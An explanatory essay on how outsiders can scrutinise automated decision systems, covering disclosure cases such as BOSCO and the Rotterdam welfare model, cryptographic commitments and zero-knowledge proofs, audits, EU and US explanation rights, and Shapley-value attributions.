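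Without the results of past investigations, the group still couldn't tell from the formula how often a high score was followed by a real overpayment, or whether poor households had more overpayments simply because their benefits were more complicated to calculate. The fund also withheld the version then in use, so recipients could learn only how it had scored them some years before. In 2024, several organisations asked France's highest administrative court to stop the practice.

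Quintana Carretero, the judge who drafted the BOSCO ruling, has also written about learned models. He argues in *Transparencia y derecho de acceso a la información pública* that effective supervision of an AI system depends on a full record of how developers built it, including who was responsible at each step. A court order to disclose only the source code would not provide that record.

The Dutch city of Rotterdam used a learned model to rank people on welfare for fraud investigations. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, worked with the magazine WIRED to obtain the trained model and the data from past investigations used to train it. With the model, they could change one fact about an invented person and see how the score changed. Women, parents and people who spoke little Dutch tended to get higher scores. With the training data, they could examine whom the city had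 investigated and how well those people represented everyone on welfare. They couldn't have learned either of these things from the training code. Rotterdam had stopped using the model in 2021 after criticism from auditors, two years before the journalists published their results.

In March 2023 Twitter published a great deal of the code that chose posts for users' main feeds, a much larger release but in some ways a less informative one. It is a good test of voluntary disclosure, although the system didn't make decisions about benefits or bail. Readers could see the stages posts passed through and the kinds of reaction the system tried to predict. They also noticed labels for posts by Elon Musk, the owner, and by Democrats and Republicans. Twitter removed the labels, which it said it had used only to gather statistics.

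Outsiders couldn't test that explanation properly or work out why one person saw a particular post, because the company hadn't published the trained models or the users' data. They also couldn't confirm that the published code matched what Twitter was running. In January 2026 the company, by then called X, released code for a newer system in which a learned model had replaced most of the hand-written rules. Readers can learn even less from code of that kind about why one post outranks another.

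| System | What outsiders obtained | What they could establish | Who had power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOSCO, Spain | Specification, test material and use cases; a court later ordered access to the code | Some refusals contradicted the regulations | The courts and the ministry |
| Forensic Statistical Tool, New York | Source code | The program left out data without disclosing it | The trial judge |
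| Family benefits score, France | Older code with its weights | Which facts raised a score | The benefits fund and the courts |
| Welfare fraud model, Rotterdam | Trained model and training data | How scores differed between groups, and whom the city had investigated before | The city |
| Twitter's main feed | Much of the code, without trained models or user data | The general design and some questionable labels | The company |

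These cases are well known partly because most of them revealed something embarrassing. Disclosures that don't get little coverage, so the table can't show how often reading code reveals a fault. The cases do fit the distinction between rules that programmers write and rules that come from data. The code was enough to find an undisclosed step in the DNA program and to reconstruct an old French score, since the weights were in the file. In Rotterdam the journalists needed the model and its data, and people reading Twitter's code could follow it only as far as the trained models.

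Having the right files did not give anyone the power to correct a decision. In New York, a judge had made the laboratory cooperate, and the defence expert reported to a court that could exclude evidence. People who read Twitter's code could only complain in public and hope that the company would act. Civio has a court order for access, but it can't grant anyone the discount even if it finds another faulty condition in BOSCO. The ministry would have to correct the program and look for the people it had already turned down, or a court would have to make it do so.

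## Can a system be shown to follow its rules without publishing its code?

An applicant who read BOSCO's code still couldn't be sure that the ministry had used that version to assess her, or that it had used the same version for other applicants. Cryptography makes it possible to check both while keeping the code secret.

Kroll and colleagues propose cryptographic methods as a way for an operator to prove procedural regularity, which they break down into four requirements:

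1. The operator used the same rule for every decision.
2. The operator fixed and recorded the rule before it knew who the decision subjects would be.
3. Anyone who has the rule and the inputs can reproduce each decision.
4. If the rule needs random numbers, nobody with an interest in the result controls them.

An operator can apply the same rule to everybody and still target one person. A corrupt tax official who knows a woman's postcode and birth month could target her by raising the audit score of every woman with that combination. This is harder if the tax authority has to commit to its rule long before anyone files a return.

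### Sealing the rule in advance

A tax authority could use a cryptographic commitment to keep its audit rule secret and still prove later that it didn't change the rule. The commitment works like a sealed envelope that everyone can see but nobody can secretly swap.

1. The authority saves the rule as a file and adds a long random number, the opening key.
2. It runs both through a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters called a digest. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different digest.
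3. It publishes the digest in a newspaper or official gazette, so that nobody can dispute the date.
4. If a taxpayer sues, the authority gives the rule and the key to the court. The court's expert runs them through the same formula and compares the result with the published digest.

Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from a good digest, or to find a second file with the same digest. The random number stops people from finding the rule by guessing. Without it, if the rule were just an income limit, an outsider could calculate the digest for every limit up to 100,000 and see which one matched.

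The authority could still seal meaningless data, or claim to have lost the key when the court asks for it. Others would then know that it had misbehaved, but not what it was hiding. Kroll and colleagues suggest that the court could assume the worst, as courts sometimes do when a party destroys evidence. The authority could also publish digests of many rules and later open the most convenient one, so it has to state in advance which digest covers which decisions.

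### Proving a result without opening the envelope

Most people never get as far as a court that could order the operator to reveal the sealed contents. A zero-knowledge proof lets the operator convince anyone that a statement about those contents is true without revealing anything else about them.

In a textbook example, a woman claims to have coloured a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match, and she wants to prove it without revealing her colouring. She swaps the colours around at random, so that all the red countries might become blue and all the blue ones green, and seals each country's colour in its own envelope. A checker picks any border, and she opens the envelopes for the countries on either side. He sees two different colours but learns nothing about the rest of the map, because she has just swapped the colours. She then swaps them again and reseals the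 envelopes, and he picks another border.

If she is lying, checking at least one of the borders will expose the lie. On a map with 100 borders, the checker has at least a one-in-a-hundred chance of picking such a border in each round. After 2,000 rounds, the chance that her lie is still undetected is less than one in 500 million.

The example is useful because computer scientists can translate a claim such as "this sealed rule, applied to this sealed tax return, gives this result" into a colouring puzzle of the same kind. Commitments replace the envelopes. Newer methods are much faster, and many let the operator publish a single file that anyone can check.

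In Kroll and colleagues' scheme, the operator publishes separate commitments to the rule, the applicant's data and the outcome for each decision. A proof shows that applying the rule to the data gives that outcome. If the commitment to the rule is the same for every applicant, the operator applied the same rule to all of them.

An operator can also prove some facts about the rule itself. A lender's program could calculate each score twice, the second time with the applicant's sex reversed, and the proof could show that the two scores matched. A match would not rule out a model that infers sex from something else, such as occupation.

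### Choosing random numbers that nobody controls

Before committing to a seed, the number that starts a random sequence, an official can try many in private. Part of the seed therefore has to come from somebody else.

Suppose the operator, a charity and an applicants' association each choose a digit in secret and publish a commitment to it. Once all three commitments are public, they reveal their digits, say 7, 4 and 9, add them and keep the last digit of the total, 0. If even one of them chose at random and kept the choice secret, the result is random whatever the other two did. Without the commitments, whoever revealed their digit last could choose the result. Someone who dislikes the total could still refuse to reveal a digit, so the rules need to specify what happens then.

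Real seeds are much longer, and they can also come from dice, lottery balls or a public service that broadcasts random numbers. Kroll and colleagues recommend mixing several sources because each has weaknesses. The physical draw in the 1969 US military draft lottery favoured some birth months over others. An employee of an American lottery association installed software on the computer that made the draw and used what he learned to buy winning tickets.

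### The US diversity visa lottery

The diversity visa lottery offers up to 55,000 immigrant visas a year to people from countries that send few immigrants to the United States. The State Department's *DV 2026* counted 20,822,624 qualified entries for a recent draw. About 129,516 people, including the winners' spouses and children, could then apply for a visa.

The department must run the draw in three steps. It numbers the entries for each region as they arrive, a computer puts those numbers in random order, and the department takes as many entries as it needs from the top of each list. In the 2012 lottery, a new program skipped the second step and took entries in the order they were stored, as the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained in *Smirnov v. Clinton* (2012). As a result, 98% of the winners had entered on the first two days of a thirty-day period. About 22,000 people had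 already read that they had won when the department closed the website. The department cancelled the results and held a new draw, in which most of the people who sued over the cancellation were not selected.

The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (2011) blames poor testing. The department had stopped using a commercial statistics package that had worked for years and asked a contractor to write a replacement. The contractor's tests checked only that each region had the right limit and that the total number of winners was correct, so a program that picked the earliest entries would pass both.

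An outside programmer with the code might have noticed that the program never shuffled the list. But publishing even a correct program wouldn't prove that the department had held a fair draw. According to Kroll and colleagues, the software appeared to take its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so running it again would produce different winners. Outsiders would also need the list of entrants, and entrants generally don't want anyone to know they applied. If the department published record numbers instead of names, it could give a winning number to a favoured person after the draw.

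Suspicion of the visa draw can endanger the winners. Some people believe that the US government gives the visas to its friends, and those who think a winner earned hers by collaborating may retaliate against her at home. She benefits if even people who distrust the department can confirm that she won by luck.

In outline, the redesign that Kroll and colleagues propose could work like this:

1. Long before registration opens, the department publishes a commitment to its program and another to its own part of the seed.
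2. When registration closes, it publishes a commitment to the full list of entries.
3. Outside organisations or a public ceremony then supply the rest of the seed.
4. The program uses the seed to rank the entries. For instance, it could calculate a digest from the seed and each entry's number, and sort the entries by digest.
5. The department announces the winners, with a zero-knowledge proof that the sealed program, the sealed list and the seed produce exactly that result.

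The department must seal the list before anyone knows the seed, or it could add a friend under a number it knows will win. Even then, it could add fake entries before sealing the list and give any place they won to whomever it liked. Kroll and colleagues admit that fake entries are hard to rule out, and they point to methods from secure electronic voting.

This redesign alone would not have prevented the 2012 failure. The department would have sealed a program that ignored the seed, and a valid proof would have shown only that the department faithfully applied that program to almost 15 million entries. Kroll and colleagues therefore also want an oversight body to check that the code carries out the statute. Even running the program on the same list with two different seeds would have helped, because identical winners would have shown that it wasn't drawing at random.

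The next draw has no date. The National Law Review's *2027 Diversity Visa Lottery Remains on Hold After Ninth Circuit Stay* (2026) reports that registration was still closed on 2 November 2026, after an appeals court suspended an order to open it. *Green card update* (Rahman, 2026) reports that a Russian lawyer in Los Angeles filed a new lawsuit on 1 November. Both cases are about whether the government must open the lottery, not how it picks the winners.

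### How far proofs for learned models have come

A lottery program does little more than sort a list, but a large language model performs billions of multiplications to produce one token (a word or part of a word). A full zero-knowledge proof has to cover all of those multiplications.

*DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking that a provider ran the model it promised, reports how long earlier proof methods took. One general-purpose tool took about 2,646 seconds per token for the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Another system, zkLLM, needed 986 seconds for commitments and 803 seconds to prove one pass through the 13-billion-parameter version. *DiFR* calls such methods impractical for production, since at that rate the proofs for a 2,000-token answer would take weeks.

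But a credit or fraud model can produce a score in one pass. Taking thirteen minutes to generate a proof would be far too slow at a shop checkout but might be acceptable for a benefits claim that takes an agency a month to decide.

More recent figures are lower, although the tasks differ too much for a precise comparison. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM's proving time on the seven-billion-parameter model at 388.3 seconds. Checking the proof took 2.36 seconds, which matters if thousands of applicants are to check their own results. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tested proofs of training on models with between 0.125 billion and 13 billion parameters. Proving times rose from 15.7 to 130.6 seconds, so a model about 100 times larger took only about eight times as long. These times are for a single challenge of 512 tokens, not for a whole training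 run.

Other researchers save time by changing what they prove or how they divide the work. *Towards Verifiable AI* also presents its own method, whose proofs take about 12 milliseconds to check. But the method replaces zkLLM's cryptographic assumptions with weaker ones, and its proofs include some of the model's weights, which is a drawback for an operator that wants to keep the model secret. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately, so that many computers can work at once. Its proofs are about 6.9 kilobytes per layer, but that figure comes from layers much narrower than those of today's large models.

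All these measurements come from experiments on language models, but many of the models that score borrowers or benefit claimants are far smaller. A formula that weighs fifty facts about a borrower needs only about fifty multiplications, so a lender that uses one can't plausibly object that a proof would take too long.

### Valid proofs of bad decisions

Suppose a lender commits to its credit formula and an applicant's data without revealing either, but a clerk has entered two missed payments for her when she had one. The lender refuses her and can still produce a valid proof that it followed its rule. If the lender opens the commitment to her data for her, she can show which wrong figure it used.

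The same is true of mistakes in the rule. If a misplaced line of code made BOSCO turn down widowed pensioners, the ministry could still prove that it had turned them all down in the same way.

A fair draw also can't correct mistakes about who is eligible, whichever seed it uses. The State Department said in its *Update on Diversity Visa (DV) Program 2026* (2025) that the results may have shown a small number of entrants from Cuba as winners, although Cubans were not eligible that year.

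Finding out whether a rule is accurate, lawful and fair, and whether the inputs were true, takes an audit.

### Auditing from outside and from inside

In a black-box audit, the auditor sees only what goes into a system and what comes out. Researchers have also used this method to study human decisions. In a 1991 study that Kroll and colleagues cite, testers all used the same bargaining strategy with car dealers, but women and minority testers got worse prices than white men. The researcher could show this without knowing how the dealers set their prices.

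In a later experiment on online advertising, changing a user's stated gender changed which ads for highly paid jobs appeared. The researchers couldn't identify the cause or tell whether the result would hold beyond their data.

Outsiders can also miss rare faults. If a program treats one applicant in 10,000 wrongly, an auditor who tries 1,000 random cases has less than a 10% chance of triggering the fault.

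| What the auditor wants to know | Black-box audit | Audit with code, model and data |
|---|---|---|
| Do two groups get different results? | Yes, with enough test cases | Yes, including on the operator's real cases |
| Why do the results differ? | Rarely | Often for written rules, less reliably for learned models |
| Is there a rare exception? | Only if a test case triggers it | Often, if programmers wrote it into the code |
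| Did the developers use poor training data or predict the wrong outcome? | No, though odd results may raise suspicion | Yes, if the operator kept records |
| Is this the version in use? | Yes, if the auditor tests the live system | Only with further evidence, such as a commitment |

A system may also behave differently under test than in ordinary use.

The fault in the 2012 visa lottery allows a comparison of the two approaches. Outsiders noticed the pattern from the results alone, and the department closed the website four days after publishing them. Finding the cause required inside access, as did explaining that the few later winners were selected because of how the database filled gaps on its hard drives. The contractor, however, had full access before the draw and still missed the fault. One case can't establish which method finds more faults in general, but this one shows that inside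 access is of little use to an examiner who doesn't check the property that matters.

An inside audit also loses its value if the operator later changes the software. Kroll and colleagues report that American election officials have often used uncertified updates to voting software to get new features or bug fixes. A commitment would expose such a change, because the auditor calculates the digest of the version she examined and the operator has to prove that each later decision came from the program with that digest.

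The public still has to trust the auditor, who sees material that others can't. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* warns that a weak audit can be worse than none because it gives a firm an excuse. Google once submitted a privacy assessment that suggested perfect compliance over a period when several courts had ruled against the company. Such assessments measure a firm against its own goals, whereas a proper audit would use standards set by someone else.

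Facebook's civil rights audit, which ended in 2020, had a different weakness. The auditors were independent and wrote a harsh report, but the arrangement did not require the company to make the changes they wanted, and its chief operating officer replied that it would not make every one.

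## What explanation of an automated decision does the law require?

An audit can show that a lender's system treats thousands of people badly, but it doesn't tell any one of them why the lender turned them down. Several laws require the operator to give applicants some explanation. The European laws apply mainly because a machine made the decision. The main American law applies to any refusal of credit, including one that a bank manager decided alone.

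### The GDPR's wording and the dispute of 2017

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. It calls the operator a "controller" and the person a "data subject", and it deals with automated decisions in these places:

- Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A firm may still make such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, she can ask for a human to intervene, give her side and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions has to contain its own safeguards.
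- Articles 13 and 14 require a firm that makes decisions of this kind to say so and to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Article 13 applies when the firm gets the data from the person herself, and Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere.
- Article 15 entitles her to the same information on request, along with a copy of her data.
- Recital 71, in the preamble, adds that she should have a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". A recital helps courts interpret a regulation but creates no duty by itself.

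The right to an explanation therefore appears only in the non-binding part of the GDPR. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that this was deliberate, since the legislators had considered putting such a right in the binding text and had not done so. They also pointed out that a firm must provide the information required by Articles 13 and 14 around the time it collects the data, usually before it has made any decision, so that information can only describe the system in general. Because Article 15 uses the same words, they thought it should be read the same way.

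Selbst and Powles replied the same year in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, arguing that information is "meaningful" only if it helps the person use her other rights, above all the right to contest the decision.

On the first reading, a lender could tell every applicant that it considers missed payments and time at the current address. On the second, it would have to tell a rejected applicant that it refused her because of her two missed payments. Wachter and colleagues were right about the status of the recital, but their reading of Article 15 was weaker. People often request information under that article after a refusal, when a general description of the system does little to help them contest the decision.

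### When a score counts as the decision

Before the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, settled that dispute, it had to consider firms that calculate scores for others to use. A German woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau, how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

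The court rejected this argument in December 2023. Richard de la Tour (2024) summarised the ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, an advisory opinion for a later case. A bureau that automatically calculates how likely someone is to pay is already making an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the result to agree, carry out or end a contract with that person.

Otherwise the applicant would have had no way to get an explanation of how her score worked. The bank would have had a duty to explain the score without knowing how it worked, and the bureau, which did know, would have had no such duty.

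The ruling leaves open how strongly a score must influence a decision for Article 22 to apply. If a bank refuses nearly everyone below a certain score, the score counts as the decision. If a loan officer reads the score together with payslips and bank statements and often disagrees with it, Article 22 probably doesn't apply, and the applicant can't count on getting the explanation it would require. A firm can therefore avoid the duty to explain by giving an employee a real say in the decision, so it has a reason to exaggerate the employee's role.

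### A refusal over ten euros a month

The leading case on what an explanation must contain began in Austria, when a mobile phone operator refused to conclude or extend a €10-a-month contract with a woman known in the case as CK. An automated credit assessment by the firm now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she could not afford it.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the firm to explain the logic of the assessment. The firm appealed, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything it hadn't already told her. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the firm had given her information that included a score and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic facts about her "equal weighting". The information showed that her credit standing was very good, which made it harder to understand why she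 had been refused.

Even a true statement that all factors were weighted equally explains very little. Suppose a bureau gives each applicant between 0 and 100 points for age, for address and for number of recent moves, and passes anyone whose average is at least 50. An applicant with 80 points for age, 5 for address and 35 for moves averages 40 and fails. The bureau weighted the three factors equally, but she failed mainly because of her address. She could find this out only by learning how many points she received for each factor.

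An Austrian federal court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, and its decision became final. The firm told her nothing more. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the firm had already done enough, so CK sued again. The Vienna court now had to spell out exactly what the firm must disclose, and it appointed an expert, who listed four things as a minimum:

1. the personal data about CK that the firm had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
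2. the mathematical formula behind the score;
3. the value the firm had assigned to her for each factor;
4. the intervals within which different data received the same value, for example the range of ages that the firm treated alike.

The expert also wanted CK to be able to check that all this was true. She could recalculate her score from the formula and her own values, but a dishonest firm could invent a formula that produced the same score. The expert therefore wanted the firm to also supply scores it had calculated for other people by the same rule, over the six months before and the six months after hers. Richard de la Tour's fuller account of the expert's report specifies at least 25 comparable cases, without anonymising them.

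The comparison would make it much harder to invent a formula, since a false one would have to fit everyone on the list. It would also reveal the credit profiles of 25 strangers to CK. A cryptographic commitment to the formula, with a zero-knowledge proof, could provide a similar check without exposing anyone, but nobody in the case appears to have proposed this.

### What the court held to be enough

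On 27 February 2025, more than five years after CK had won in Austria, the Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives people a genuine right to an explanation of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced for them. The court used recital 71 to interpret the binding article. It also reasoned from the purpose of the right, much as Selbst and Powles had, saying that a person who doesn't understand the reasons for a decision can't effectively contest it.

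The firm must give her a concise, easily understood explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to tell which of her personal data the firm used. The complexity of the calculation doesn't excuse the firm from explaining it.

The court also held that a firm does not meet this duty merely by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise or intelligible enough. This is sensible if the aim is to help people understand a decision, since most could do nothing with a page of equations, and a firm could otherwise comply without making anything clear to its customers. But the expert wanted the formula so that CK could check the firm's account, and the court, quoting official guidelines, said that firms need not necessarily disclose the full algorithm.

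The court suggested that it might be enough, for example, to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This kind of explanation, called a counterfactual, works well for the simple credit formula used earlier, which starts at 2, subtracts 1.5 for each missed payment, adds 0.1 for each year at the current address and approves anyone above zero. An applicant with two recorded missed payments and three years at her address scores −0.7, so the lender refuses her. The lender could truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan with one missed payment, or that she would have got it with eight more years at her address, which would raise her score to 0.1. If a clerk had recorded two missed payments when there was only one, only the first statement would alert her to the mistake. The court didn't say which changes a firm has to mention.

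Article 15 also entitles her to a copy of her data, which gives her another way to find the mistake. The court treated this right as separate from the right to an explanation. She can use the copy to check the facts and the explanation to learn what the firm did with them. She can't learn from either one whether a missed payment should have a weight of 1.5, or how the lender treats other people.

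In CK's case, the words "actually applied" mean that the firm has to explain any difference between the assessment the phone company received and the favourable one she had seen. But she still depends on the firm to describe its calculation honestly, unless an authority or a court checks the explanation.

### Who weighs a trade secret

Austrian law had excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would reveal a business or trade secret. The Court of Justice held that EU law doesn't allow such a rule, because the competing interests must be weighed in each case. A firm that claims a secret, or says that an explanation would expose other people's data, must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see.

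This takes the decision away from the party with the most reason to withhold information. Someone with technical knowledge could also test the explanation against the real formula, as the Vienna expert wanted. But the person herself may never get the details she needs to argue her case, a drawback that the Vienna court had already noticed and Richard de la Tour records. She also has to bring a complaint. CK pursued hers through an authority and three courts over a contract worth €120 a year. The Court of Justice interpreted the law but left the Vienna court to apply it.

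### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 gives people a right to an explanation of decisions made about them on the basis of a high-risk AI system's output, even if the decision isn't fully automated. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The operator must then give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

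The right to an explanation in Article 86 applies to most of the systems in Annex III, the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes recruitment, credit scoring, access to public benefits and much police work. It helps most when a caseworker considers a score but makes the decision herself, because the GDPR's rules on automated decisions may not apply then. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so many borrowers will have little use for it after the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings on the GDPR.

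Article 86 places the duty to explain on the organisation that uses the system, which may have bought it and may not know why it gives a particular score. The article does not entitle the person to a new decision. An explanation of the system's "role" could also give little detail, for example only that the officer considered a medium risk score together with the file. No court has yet settled how much more the explanation must include.

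Legislators have delayed the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announced Parliament's approval of the amendments on 16 June 2026, and the member states' governments approved them on 29 June. Matheson's *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI used as a safety component and covered by EU sectoral legislation. Only the first date matters here, because Article 86 is limited to Annex III.

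Article 86's own starting date is less clear. The article is outside the chapter on high-risk systems, and the Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, so a claimant could argue that the right already exists. An operator would reply that a system can't be high-risk before the rules that classify it apply. The operator's argument seems stronger, so a claimant would be unwise to rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

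### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a bill that would amend several digital laws, including the GDPR. It would replace the right in Article 22 not to be subject to an automated decision with a list of conditions under which a firm may make one. The conditions would stay roughly the same, except that a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

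A lender that relies on the contract exception currently has to explain why its staff can't read the applications. The proposal would remove this requirement. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's chamber of labour, objected that the proposal would make automated decisions easier.

Member state governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, resisted the new structure. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed signs that an early compromise had dropped it. The Council's April note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), confirms that the text at that stage kept the prohibition with limited exceptions. The note moves the Commission's point about contracts into a recital, which would say that automation need not be the only way to make the decision. Firms would get much of what the Commission had offered, but in a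 less binding form.

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. A summary by SCL, a British society for technology law, covers the definition of personal data, scientific research, cookies and data breach reporting, but mentions no change to Article 22. This is consistent with the April compromise having survived, since a return to the Commission's structure would have been a major change. However, a summary is weak evidence about the exact wording.

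Parliament has moved more slowly. In June its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft, which MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) describes as largely keeping an earlier draft's safeguards on automated decisions. Members then proposed many amendments; *Ranking*, by the Austrian privacy group noyb, analyses more than 1,000 on privacy alone. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reports that, as of 24 November, talks with the Council still had to wait for Parliament to adopt a position. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) records that national leaders had asked for an agreement before the end of 2026. The existing Article 22 applies until both institutions agree on a text.

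Another part of the bill could matter more to someone like CK. AK Europa reads the Commission's proposal as allowing people to use the right of access only for data protection purposes. A firm could then argue that her real purpose was to get a phone contract. She would have a good answer, because the Court of Justice has held that the right exists to let people check that a firm holds correct data about them and uses it lawfully, but a firm could still use the argument to delay. The Council's April note refers to requests with "abusive intention", which sounds harder for a firm to prove.

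### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The United States has no general counterpart to Article 22 of the GDPR, but it required lenders to explain credit refusals decades before the GDPR. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. A lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Under Regulation B, it isn't enough to cite the lender's internal standards or say that she failed to reach a qualifying score.

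The statement of reasons required by Regulation B can be modest. The regulation's official commentary advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender must name each factor but needn't explain how it counted against the applicant, so the notice can say "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. The reasons must be the real ones, even if their connection with creditworthiness, such as that of a car's age, would be unclear to the applicant.

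The applicant in the earlier example might therefore learn only that the lender refused her because of late payments, not how many it had counted or how close she came to approval. If the lender used a report from a credit bureau, a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, lets her get a free copy and dispute mistakes in it. That helps if the bureau recorded an extra missed payment, but not if the lender's clerk did.

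In return, and unlike CK, she doesn't have to prove that a machine made the decision, and she often receives the reasons without asking for them. How a lender should work out the principal reasons for a complex model's score is a technical question, and different methods give different answers.

In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, stated that lenders may not use a model so complex that they can't give specific and accurate reasons for their decisions. In a 2023 circular, it added that they can't just tick the nearest reason on the government's sample form. For instance, if a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where she shopped, "purchasing history" would be too vague.

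In May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents at once and said it would issue new ones only where necessary. Lenders can't be sure that it would still insist on its strict reading from 2022 and 2023. But the circulars only interpreted the law. The duty to give specific reasons is in the statute and Regulation B, so withdrawing guidance can't remove it, though weaker enforcement can reduce its effect.

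### Scores that nobody could verify

American public bodies must also respect the constitutional right to due process, which protects people when the government takes away something they are entitled to, such as a secure job. Houston's school district rated teachers partly by a statistical score, which a private company calculated from their pupils' test results, and it could dismiss those with low scores. The company treated its formulas and software as trade secrets, and the district didn't check the scores itself.

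The teachers' union sued, and in May 2017 a federal judge allowed its due process claim to go to trial in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*. Teachers couldn't reproduce their own scores, so they had no way to find out whether they had lost their jobs because of a typing error or a bug. The district conceded that correcting one teacher's score would require running the whole analysis again, at considerable expense, and might change other teachers' scores.

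The judge accepted that the company could keep its secrets, but if the teachers won, the district might have to stop dismissing people based on secret scores. The two sides settled that October, before trial. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers using scores they couldn't verify, and it paid $237,000 towards the union's legal fees.

The teachers wanted more than reasons; they wanted enough information to repeat the calculation, as the Vienna expert did in CK's case. The case is a limited precedent because it is one trial judge's preliminary ruling, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court had been more tolerant of a secret risk score in *State v. Loomis* a year earlier. Due process also does not protect people whom a private lender or employer rejects.

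### California and Colorado

Two states have adopted broader rules for private firms, both with duties that start on 1 January 2027. California's regulations took effect at the start of 2026, but firms already using automated technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing, education or health care, have until that date to comply. A firm must tell people before it uses the technology on them, and in many cases let them opt out. If a person asks, the firm must explain its purpose in using the technology, the logic that produced that person's result, and how it used the result.

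California's requirement is close to the European right in substance but covers fewer decisions. Besides the exemption for human involvement, the rules don't bind government agencies, so they don't entitle a Californian benefits claimant to an explanation. The state's privacy law also excludes much of the data that banks use to decide on loans, because a federal law already governs it.

Colorado passed a more ambitious act in 2024. It would have required firms to take care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to give people the principal reasons for an adverse decision. The legislature postponed it from February to June 2026, then replaced it with a narrower law in May 2026, before it took effect. The new law drops the general duty to prevent discrimination but keeps duties towards the individual. After an adverse decision, a firm must describe in plain language what it decided and what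 part the technology played. It must also let the person correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider.

The new Colorado law may be nearly as useful as the old one for an applicant with a mistake in her file, but it does much less about a model that is wrong about a whole group of people.

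## How are reasons for a single decision produced, and are they true of the model?

European and American law can both require a lender to tell a rejected applicant the real reasons, but neither prescribes a single method for finding them. A lender that scores applicants by adding up a few weighted facts can read the reasons off its formula. If its model combines hundreds of facts, someone has to run a second procedure, usually after the decision, to extract reasons, and the applicant receives the result.

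The main procedures are easiest to compare on a model small enough to see in full. In this invented example, a lender scores applicants only on whether they have a steady job and whether their payment record is clean, and approves anyone who scores at least 60.

| Steady job | Clean record | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | Refuse |
| Yes | No | 40 | Refuse |
| No | Yes | 30 | Refuse |
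| Yes | Yes | 90 | Approve |

Together, the two facts add more to the score than the sum of their separate effects, which is 40 + 30 = 70. An applicant with neither fact scores 0, and she wants to know why the lender refused her.

### Dividing a score with Shapley values

Feature attribution methods divide the score among the facts. SHAP, one of the most widely used, applies a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among the partners. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) illustrates the rule with a shared taxi that costs $20. If Alice books it, the fare starts at $10 and Bob adds $10. If Bob books it, the fare starts at $15 because he has a worse rating, and Alice adds $5. Alice's fair share is the average of what she adds in the two cases, $7.50, and Bob's is $12.50.

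To apply this to the loan, we need somebody to compare the applicant with. Take an applicant who has both a job and a clean record, and turn the first applicant into the second one fact at a time:

- If the job comes first, it adds 40 points (from 0 to 40), and the record then adds 50 (from 40 to 90).
- If the record comes first, it adds 30 points (from 0 to 30), and the job then adds 60 (from 30 to 90).

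The job's Shapley value is the average of 40 and 60, which is 50. The record's value is the average of 50 and 30, which is 40. The two values add up to the whole gap of 90.

For a model with n facts, the Shapley value of fact i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other facts. The term v(S) is the score when the facts in S have the comparison person's values and the rest keep the applicant's. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the facts in S come before fact i. Twenty facts can be arranged in more than two quintillion orders, so software usually has to take shortcuts or estimate the result from a sample.

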